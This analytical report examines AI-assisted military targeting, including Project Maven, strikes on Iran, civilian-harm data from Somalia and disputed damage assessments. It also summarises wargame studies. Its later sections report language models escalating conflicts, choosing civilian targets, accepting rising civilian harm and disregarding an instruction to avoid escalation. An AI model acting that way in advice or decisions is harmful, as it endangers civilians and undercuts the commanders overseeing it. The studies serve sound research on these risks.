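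They also fit a simpler explanation, that surviving commanders ordered a retaliation plan the armed forces had drawn up long before. The two explanations would look the same from a base in Kuwait. Telling them apart would require the orders themselves, intercepted communications or testimony from Iranian officers. The target list that soldiers at Port Shuaiba described is some evidence of planning, but it does not show who had authority to act on it.

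Events later in the war suggest that someone was in control of Iran's forces by then. Iran's rate of fire fell more than its launcher losses alone would explain, as if commanders were saving missiles, and Iran was able to agree to a ceasefire. These events are weak evidence about the first 48 hours, when pre-delegation would have mattered most.

If units did fire on standing orders, the political choice of targets would still explain more of the escalation than the pace of targeting would. Killing the supreme leader, a single target, did not require a system that could process hundreds of sites a day. Software may well have helped Israel locate him, but leaders would have had time to discuss whether to kill a head of state at the start of a war.

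### Supporting the chain or controlling it

Former American commanders argue that critics misunderstand what the software does. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the main issue is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it. His standard is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his staff collected far more information than their analysts could process and often left much of it "on the floor". He favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through the material much faster.

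Minab supports Votel's point more than it may seem to. The analyst's 2019 note was the kind of information that goes unused. A system that searched every intelligence database for conflicts with the target list might have found it. If somebody had connected the databases and the system had found the note, more automation in the upstream steps would have saved lives. Palantir's later changes to Maven are a step toward such a system.

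Deptula's distinction is right about the law and about flash war. As far as anyone has shown, a person approved every American strike on Iran, and no machine on either side could start an exchange of fire by itself. But the distinction does not refute the upstream account, because the officer who approved the strike on the school controlled the kill chain in Deptula's sense. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who had pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American airstrike in Syria, gave Task & Purpose a more demanding list of requirements, which included data quality, robust validation and human oversight.

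Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, argued that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace humans with AI, and described a sensor that detects movement and fires automatically. He gave no evidence that any of these countries had used such a weapon in this war.

A faster kill chain can crowd out the judgment of whether a lawful strike is wise, according to an essay in *War on the Rocks*. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it is wise. The essay gives the hypothetical case of an enemy commander who is a lawful target and is about to move to an unknown location, but who is also in secret ceasefire talks that his death would end. Software can speed up the legal check because the rules are fairly well defined, but no rule sets the value of a ceasefire. The essay also warns that software may effectively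 make the decision earlier, by determining which options the commander ordering the strike sees.

The essay proposes using AI as a standing critic of the target list, looking for reasons not to strike, instead of slowing the software down. This could help prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. It would help less with decisions that presidents make themselves, such as the order for an overwhelming assault, which no targeting officer was in a position to refuse.

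### Maven's first years in Somalia

Supporters of military AI also claim that it makes strikes more accurate and so protects civilians. The Iran campaign is too recent and too secret to test that claim, but Maven's early use in Somalia provides some data. American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, and other groups there for a decade when Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

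In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published an analysis comparing the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Airwars counts strikes that local sources, the US military or others attribute to American forces, and records the minimum number of civilians reported killed. The figures below are from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes the analysis.

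| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths come from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from each strike being deadlier. The change in the last row could be due to chance, since a gap of that size would appear about a quarter of the time in samples this small even if the true probability of harming civilians had stayed the same.

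The harder problem is that the rules for strikes changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes two sets of rules. According to The Intercept (2019), President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions. American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Monthly counts from March to December 2017 would show the effect of the looser rules without the software.

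The number of US strikes in Somalia changed sharply between presidents, which suggests that policy was the main factor. Barack Obama's administration carried out 48 strikes there in eight years, Trump's first administration 219 in four, and Joe Biden's 51 in four, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, who wanted fewer, although the Pentagon still had Maven. The software may have helped to supply targets when a president wanted more strikes.

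The records also have limits. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the sources changed partway through the "after" period. That older page also estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The new analysis counts at least 104 deaths in just four of those years, probably because it includes a wider set of alleged strikes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. The Intercept concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in a large enough sample of cases. Its finding of no evidence that Maven reduced harm is fair, but the same data could not easily have shown a reduction.

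One strike in Syria allows a closer look at cause. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his account.

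Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and without it the helicopters would probably not have fired. If Barakat is telling the truth, the mistake came at the fix step, when the commander had to decide in the middle of a raid who was in the vehicle. Manson reports that the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30 per cent accuracy, and at times less than 10 per cent, but this case suggests that a correct detection can be dangerous too.

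The Somali counts and the Barisha case concern harm to civilians, not escalation. A study of escalation in Somalia would have to examine how al-Shabaab responded and whether it spread its attacks to new places. In January 2020, just after the period the analysis covers, the group attacked a base in Kenya and killed three Americans, but it had been attacking Kenya for years before Maven arrived.

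## Assess: the disputed damage to Iran's nuclear sites in 2025

In the last step of the kill chain, assess, military staff carry out battle damage assessment, judging whether an attack destroyed its target. They often nominate the target again if they think it survived, and move on if they think it was destroyed. On one night in June 2025, American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. When the United States went to war with Iran eight months later, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence what the strikes had achieved.

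### How analysts judge damage

American analysts judge the physical damage to a building or vehicle, then whether it can still do its job, and then the effect on the larger system it belongs to. These judgments can differ. A bomb might leave a radar's dish standing but ruin its electronics, which is light physical damage but a complete loss of function. The air-defence network might still work almost as well if a neighbouring radar covers the gap.

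Photographs are usually the fastest way to answer the first question. According to American University's *What Damage Did the US Do to Iran’s Nuclear Program?* (2025), an article by a scholar of intelligence, images from before and after a strike can show collapsed tunnels or changes in the shape of the ground. Analysts infer what happened underground from sensors that detect radiation and tremors. Spies and intercepted calls can reveal what the enemy thinks it lost. International inspectors can go inside and count the machines, but only if the country lets them in.

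The attacker doesn't control how quickly most of this evidence arrives. A satellite has to pass over after the smoke clears, and an agent has to hear something and find a safe way to report it. Intercepted calls about a buried hall may reveal little until the enemy's own engineers have dug their way in. Software can compare the satellite photographs faster, but it can't make the evidence arrive sooner.

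There is little public evidence that software judges damage on its own. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack in six stages, the last of which is post-strike assessment. The attack is based on technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use, but this doesn't establish which of them automate the assessment, or how much of it. The Maven Smart System displays the outcomes of strikes, but a person may have entered them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has named further uses for Maven, and ExecutiveGov's list of them includes logistics, force readiness and budgeting, but not damage assessment.

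### A five-page report and a presidential claim

On the night of 21–22 June 2025, American bombers dropped 14 bombs weighing 30,000 pounds each, 12 of them on Fordow. Fordow and Natanz housed centrifuges, which enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope a bomb needs. The centrifuges at Fordow were deep inside a mountain. President Trump declared the site "completely and totally obliterated".

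The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, issued its first report the next day. Using data from US Central Command, its analysts estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than six months, according to the Washington Examiner's *US strikes only set Iranian nuclear program back by months, intelligence suggests*. People familiar with the report told CNN, in a story carried by WSVN, that the damage was mostly above ground and included the power supply and some of the buildings where Iran turned uranium into metal for bombs. The analysts also judged that the centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes, according to The Week (2025).

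Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, called the assessment "flat-out wrong" and said someone had leaked it to demean the president. Defense Secretary Hegseth objected that the DIA had labelled it "low confidence", which Fox News noted is common for first assessments. That warning was fair for a five-page report written in a day, but the claim of total destruction rested on even less evidence and called for at least as much caution.

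Hegseth later said that the strikes had "severely damaged" the programme and set it back by years, citing the CIA, Israel and international reports. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, stood beside him and left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies, according to Just Security. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission called Fordow "inoperable", according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), which also cited an American nuclear weapons expert who thought the strikes had probably destroyed 20,000 centrifuges at Fordow and Natanz.

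Some of these judgments are about different things. "Inoperable" describes Fordow's function, while "less than six months" describes how soon the whole programme could recover. A plant without electricity is inoperable, but engineers may restore it within months. But the claims about centrifuges can't both be right, because they concern the same machines. According to Avaz's *Agencija za atomsku energiju*, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, told CNN that nobody could say exactly how much damage Fordow had suffered underground. He said the terrain had changed enough that he could not rule out serious damage.

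An estimate of damage in months or years also includes a forecast of how Iran will rebuild. Israeli officials told CNN that American and Israeli attacks together had set Iran back two years, assuming it could rebuild without interference. They also found less damage at Fordow than they had expected. The American University article distinguishes puzzles, which enough evidence can solve, from mysteries, which evidence cannot solve. The state of Fordow's halls is a puzzle. Iran's choices about rebuilding are a mystery, and even its leaders may not have known what they would choose.

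### The inspectors shut out

After the June war, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into nearly all the unbombed sites but none of the bombed ones. On 27 February 2026, the day before the next war began, the agency told its member states that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. It also had no information on "the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched stockpile, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

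The missing uranium was the most important part of the damage assessment. The IAEA put it at 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, which takes little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent needed for weapons. Grossi thought the stockpile was enough for as many as ten bombs. Under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such material every month, so by the end of February they had missed about eight checks.

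Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched material, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not tell what any of it was for. The vehicles at Isfahan could have been there to clear rubble, seal the tunnels or take uranium out.

After the 2026 war had begun, the UN's nuclear agency still had not inspected any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. It also does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that day. Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, relaying Reuters, reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels.

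The strikes therefore damaged the programme and deprived the outside world of its best way of measuring it. Better software could not have made up for that, because the missing evidence was at sites that Iran kept closed.

### The stated case for war in 2026

American officials described the 2025 strikes as a success, although they could have cited doubts about the damage as a reason to bomb again. In his statement on 28 February (Fox 5 DC, *Read Trump's full statement on Iran strikes*), Trump said that the United States had "obliterated" the programme at all three sites and that Iran had then "attempted to rebuild" it. In a letter to Congress two days later, the White House (2026) said that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons "despite the success" of the 2025 operation.

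In an April address, Trump said that Iran had sought to rebuild "at a totally different location" (White House, *President Trump Delivers Powerful Primetime Address on Operation Epic Fury*, 2026). According to Common Dreams' critical account, *‘Complete Bullshit’*, Hegseth told a House committee that the 2025 strikes had destroyed Iran's capabilities but that the war was necessary because Iran had kept its "nuclear ambitions". The stated case for the war therefore rested partly on alleged rebuilding and Iran's intentions, not on any admission that the first strikes had fallen short.

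The evidence of rebuilding was weak. On 18 March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators in written testimony that Iran had made no effort since the strikes to rebuild its enrichment capability, and that cement now closed the entrances to the bombed underground sites. In her spoken opening statement she instead said that Iran "was trying to recover" from the damage. Under questioning she stood by the written version and added that Iran still intended to rebuild, Jewish Insider (2026) reports. Two weeks before her testimony, Trump had told congressional leaders that without the attack Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, according to TIME (2026).

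Her testimony came after the war had started, so it doesn't prove what the president heard in February. It may also not have been a neutral finding. The word "obliterated", which she used in writing, echoed Trump's own claim, as Roll Call (2026) observed. Press accounts of earlier intelligence had described less complete damage.

The uranium's survival may have mattered more than officials admitted. Shortly before the war, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff claimed that Iran was "a week away" from having material for a bomb, which experts doubted, according to PolitiFact. That claim makes sense only if Iran still had enriched uranium and some way to enrich it further. The 2026 argument therefore rested on whether these had survived the 2025 strikes, a question that remained unanswered even though the president publicly treated it as settled.

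### When strikes outpace the checks

Software has made it faster to nominate a target and prepare an attack, but much of the damage assessment still cannot be done until evidence arrives. If an attack cycle takes *C* minutes and a full assessment takes *A* minutes, a staff working through targets one after another can begin *A*/*C* further attacks before it learns the result of the first.

Finding, attacking and checking the missile launcher in the opening example took 72 minutes by hand and 25 with software. The final five minutes allowed only a first look from a drone. If a proper assessment takes six hours, the staff can carry out five more attacks by hand before the result arrives, or 14 with software. If the first launcher was a decoy, staff using software may have repeated the mistake 14 times by then.

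The number of analysts also matters. If they can properly assess 200 strikes a day, they can keep up with 150. At 330 a day, roughly the American average in the 2026 campaign, the backlog of strikes not properly assessed grows by 130 a day and exceeds 4,500 after five weeks.

When commanders don't know whether a strike worked, some will strike again to be safe, which can make a limited attack look to the enemy like a campaign. Others will assume success and take risks against forces that survived. In June 2025, the administration told Congress that its strikes on Iran were "limited in scope and purpose" to reduce the risk of escalation, according to *White House Releases Letter Notifying Congress of Iran Strikes* (Manes, 2025). A second raid on Fordow to make sure the first had worked would have made that harder for Tehran to believe.

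The decision to go to war in 2026 is a poor example of this mechanism. Washington had eight months to assess the damage, so a fast kill chain did not rush it. Its knowledge was weak because access had been lost. The mechanism should matter most within a campaign, when the next decision is minutes or hours away, but the public record contains hardly anything about what commanders knew when they ordered repeat strikes.

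### Would a better assessment have prevented the war?

Leaders may want to strike again whatever the analysts find, and much of the evidence from 2026 supports this. Trump's statement listed Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups and its killing of protesters as well as its nuclear programme. His letter to Congress listed missile sites, naval mining capabilities, air defences and command systems as targets, but no nuclear sites. According to ABC News, John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called Iran an "immediate threat" and cited its missile buildup, while Gabbard said that only the president could determine what was imminent. Jacobson (2026) writes in *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran’s ‘essential denuclearization’* that this year's war had done little to the nuclear programme by August, and that experts thought Iran still had its uranium and centrifuges.

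The 2003 invasion of Iraq also suggests that good access may not be enough. UN inspectors worked there until days before the war and had found no revived nuclear programme.

Still, if inspectors had been inside Fordow and Isfahan in January 2026, other governments and Congress could have tested the claim that Iran was two weeks from a weapon. The inspectors might have found empty tunnels, which would have supported the president's case, or sealed uranium, which would have made it much harder to defend. Either finding would have been a better basis for a decision about war.

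Faster assessment has a clearer benefit during a campaign, because it can avoid unnecessary repeat strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has 1,000 targets and each strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| What the staff does | Strikes | Targets destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes everything once | 1,000 | 800 |
| Strikes everything twice, without checking | 2,000 | 960 |
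| Checks perfectly, strikes the survivors again | 1,200 | 960 |
| Uses software that mistakes 30% of destroyed targets for survivors | 1,440 | 960 |
| Uses software that misses half of the survivors | 1,100 | 880 |

A perfect damage check saves 800 strikes, and even software that often wrongly reports destroyed targets as intact saves 560. Fewer strikes also mean fewer mistakes like the one at Minab. Software that misses surviving targets leads to the fewest repeat strikes, but it leaves 120 targets standing, and the staff believes 100 of them are destroyed. That could be dangerous if they are missile launchers.

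The table assumes that a second strike has the same chance of success as the first, which is wrong for a hall too deep for any bomb to reach. Damage-assessment software would also be least reliable there, because hardly anyone has checked the inside of a bombed uranium plant. For tanks and buildings, engineers can train the software on photographs of targets whose condition somebody later checked on the ground.

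A quick damage assessment can also lead to more bombing. If trusted software had shown on 22 June 2025 that Fordow's centrifuges were largely intact, advisers might have pressed for a second raid that night. Trump instead claimed complete success, and the 12-day war ended within days. PBS called the claim exaggerated and quoted Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator with Iran, who said that the attacks had "significantly degraded" the nuclear programme. But the exaggeration may have helped to stop the fighting, because a president who says the job is done has less reason to continue.

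That is a guess about a decision whose records are still secret. No public evidence from the 1991 Scud hunt, the war in Gaza or the two wars with Iran shows that an automated damage assessment drove an escalation. The known disagreements over Fordow were between people, who had too little evidence and often had a stake in the answer.

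## Experiments on whether machine advice makes people escalate

Nobody can rerun the first day of the war with Iran without Maven, but researchers can give similar people the same problem, let a machine advise only some of them, and compare the results. Such experiments lose much of the realism. Researchers have run them with survey respondents and military cadets. They have also asked senior officers what would make them trust a machine, and run simulated crises in which language models play every government. Most of this work measures something related to escalation, such as trust or whether people change their answers, rather than escalation itself.

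### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest human experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged from the wings and tail of pictured aircraft whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their original one. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it was well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

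Participants changed their answer in about 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They deferred most to the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more to the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Participants least familiar with AI switched to follow it in 19 per cent of rounds, those in the middle in up to 29 per cent, and the most familiar in 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. A short training course might therefore make soldiers trust software more than they should, although the experiment compared people with different levels of familiarity and did not follow anyone through training.

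Changing an answer is not always a mistake. Suppose a participant is right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *a*, and they disagree about whether a plane is friendly. One of them must be right, and the odds that it is the adviser are

*a*(1 − *p*) to *p*(1 − *a*)

These odds favour the adviser whenever *a* is larger than *p*. In the practice rounds, participants got 2.65 out of 5 right on average, or 53 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as having "extensive testing and training". The advice was right only about half the time, but participants didn't know that, so some of what the experiment counts as automation bias was probably a sensible decision based on a misleading description.

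### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Their analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. Their headline figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's quality, switching nearly twice as often when it was well tested.

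Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, but say they cannot prove it. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores, which were much higher for the cadets (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent for the civilians). But the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Cadets also have no experience of command, so the result may not hold for tired officers in an operations centre.

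The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they attribute to algorithm aversion, the tendency to dismiss a machine's output even when it deserves trust. The figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues describe the rounds they analysed as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant. But four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have seen advice in about 524 rounds, whether or not it contradicted them, and the analysis covers 516.

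Aversion to automation can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. In her essay for Perry World House, Kahn gives a routine example of justified trust. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick during an F/A-18's catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer controls the aircraft more safely.

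The experiment by Kahn and colleagues covers only one kind of automation bias, in which a person acts on bad advice. It could not test the other kind, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The reported over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike was of this second kind.

### What senior officers say they trust

Identifying aircraft as a cadet is very different from advising a president as a general. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train officers who may become generals and admirals. In October 2023 he asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army uses a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated their trust in the technology in nine versions of the scenario, which varied features such as the technology's purpose, precision, degree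 of autonomy and effect on casualties. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more if it kept some human control and followed international rules. Their trust averaged 0.68 for collecting intelligence and 0.66 for protecting forces, both higher than for strikes.

This pattern is reassuring about flash war, since these officers are wary of fully autonomous weapons. It is less reassuring about the upstream account, because the officers trusted AI most for intelligence, which feeds the find and fix steps, and an error there may reach the commander as a fact about the enemy. However, the differences between purposes were small, and the officers rated descriptions rather than using a system or making a decision in a crisis, so the survey cannot show whether trust would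 make them more aggressive.

Another kind of experiment compares machines with human planners. In a US Air Force exercise reported by Breaking Defense (2026), the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. That is a good reason to use the tools, but a plan without errors can still be a bad idea. Speed and error counts also do not show whether a commander who gets more plans sooner would choose a more aggressive one.

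### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to studying escalation. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a wargame with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams, then had three OpenAI language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulate teams playing the same game. The experts and models never played each other, and no expert received a model's advice.

The teams advise the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, each team recommends a response and sets rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well the crew was trained.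 By the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and a misfire has caused casualties among the militia. China then either escalates or tries to preserve the status quo, and the team chooses again.

The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no detectable difference to the experts' decisions, but China's behaviour did. This fits the view that people in a crisis react more to the enemy than to their own equipment, but the evidence is weak because 48 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect of accuracy or training. Every team also learned that the AI weapon had misfired, so the game cannot show whether a sailor's mistake would have led to a different response.

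The models behaved much like the experts overall but differed on many individual choices. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. On the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational. When the researchers added the president's priorities to its instructions, it fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list.

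The models' simulated team discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement that might make a real team reconsider. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. A staff using a model to predict how opposing leaders would argue could therefore get the same answer for very different leaders.

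### Language models playing every government

Lamparth and colleagues cite early US military wargames in which play became more "rational" but also involved more use of nuclear weapons after computer models replaced people.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested whether language models escalate conflicts. Their simulation had eight fictional countries, all played by copies of the same model, and ran for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat) escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained towards preferred behaviour using human ratings, escalated the most.

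*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), the source of this summary, then tested how easily a user could reduce the escalation. Elbaum and Panter ran the version of the game that starts without a conflict and used Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate more than the earlier ones. Each action has a score, from −2 for the most conciliatory to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tried lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

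| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask it to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the default settings, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per game, or about six in total across the eight countries and ten games. When the researchers asked the model to consider de-escalation, no country took any, though countries still escalated somewhat over the 14 days.

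Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that much of the alarming behaviour depends on settings that any user can change. But a planner who wants aggressive options could presumably get them just as easily by changing the same settings. Their scoring also doesn't count whether a country achieves its goals, so a country that surrendered at once could score well. They tested one model and accept that others may respond differently.

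Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 chose in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models chose some civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The average civilian harm the models accepted, on Drinkall's scale of simulated casualties, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. This looks like vertical escalation, and it resembles how limits on civilian deaths can loosen during a real war. Drinkall tested publicly available models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

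It is hard to say whether newer models escalate less, because researchers have rarely run old and new models through the same game.

| Study | More aggressive | Less aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4-Base | Four models trained on human ratings |
| Jensen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Drinkall | LLaMA-3.1 | Gemini-2.5 |

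Jensen and colleagues asked seven models to choose responses to 400 geopolitical scenarios. The models were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain.

The choice of model matters, but the table shows no steady trend over time. GPT-4-Base and GPT-4 belong to the same generation but behaved differently, which suggests that training is a cause. GPT-4o, the newest of Lamparth and colleagues' models, was less confrontational than GPT-3.5 but also less like the human experts. All the models in the table came out before the 2026 war with Iran, so they are a poor guide to what a newer model would advise.

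### A model's move and a person's order

In the simulations, a model plays the leader and makes the decision itself. Supporters of the upstream account worry about cases in which a leader or officer reads a machine's output and then decides. The simulations leave out this person, who may ignore the advice, ask for another option or call the other government.

They also leave out differences between opponents. When copies of one model play all eight countries, every country has the same habits and, in terms of the flash-war model, roughly the same *g*. If the model tends to answer an attack with a larger one, no country in the game is likely to break the cycle, though a human opponent might, as General Perroots did in 1983.

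A simple formula connects the two kinds of experiment. Let *u* be the share of decisions in which the machine recommends more force than the officer would have chosen alone, *d* the share in which it recommends less, and *f* the chance that the officer follows it. The net share of decisions that become more forceful is

*f* × (*u* − *d*)

The simulations offer clues about *u* and *d*, and the aircraft experiments about *f*. Suppose *f* is 8 per cent, *u* is 30 per cent and *d* is 10 per cent. The machine then makes a net 1.6 per cent of decisions more forceful, which is less than one in a campaign of 50 decisions but 16 in a campaign of 1,000. If *d* is larger than *u*, the net effect is less forceful decisions. This is possible, because the models in the Taiwan game held fire more often than the experts did in the first move.

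These numbers are only illustrative. A rate measured with pictures of aircraft may not apply to air strikes, and officers may defer more as the list of targets grows. The model-only simulations had no deadlines, and a single turn could cover a whole day. The aircraft experiments did have deadlines, but participants had no list of targets, no enemy who could respond and no authority to fire.

Language models may also be the wrong software to study. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists selecting targets and generating courses of action as separate tasks. An image-recognition program that finds targets does not propose courses of action. If it makes a war worse, it probably does so by giving people more to attack and less time to think.

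### The missing experiment

To test the upstream account directly, researchers would have to give similar teams the same crisis and authority, and change only how many targets the software nominates and how fast. None of the experiments above did this, and RAND's 2020 wargame had no comparison game.

Each team could have a commander, an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a planner, all serving officers. The scenario might be a border clash between two nuclear-armed states, with a scripted enemy that always responds to the same move in the same way. Every team could approve a strike, refuse it, ask for a newer photograph or propose a ceasefire. The researchers would prepare all the nominations in advance, with the same mix of easy and dangerous cases, and present them on the same screen.

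More targets in a fixed time also means less time for each, so the researchers would need four versions to separate the two effects.

| Version | Targets | Time allowed | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list, ample time | 5 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Long list, little time | 50 | 30 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Short list, little time | 5 | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Long list, ample time | 50 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |

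If the teams with 36 seconds per target escalated more, whatever the length of their list, the cause would be haste. If the teams with 50 targets escalated more even with six minutes for each, the cause would be the supply of targets. If all four groups behaved alike, that would be strong evidence against this part of the upstream account. Thirty-six seconds is not extreme, since one Israeli officer claimed to have spent about 20 seconds on each name.

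Teams with more targets can attack more of them, so the researchers should record more than the number of strikes. They should record the approval rate for each dangerous nomination, such as a launcher that might carry nuclear missiles, to see whether officers became less careful. They should also record the chance that a team approves at least one such strike, to see how much danger a longer list creates even when judgment is unchanged. Suppose one nomination in five is dangerous and a team approves each dangerous one with a probability of 10 per cent. A team with five targets then has a 10 per cent chance of approving at least one dangerous strike, and a team with 50 has a 65 per cent chance.

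The experiment would need many officers. Suppose 20 per cent of teams with ample time cross a threshold that matters to the enemy, and 40 per cent of hurried teams do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 82 teams in each group, or 164 teams and 656 officers in all. With 48 teams, as in the Taiwan game, they would have only about a one-in-three chance.

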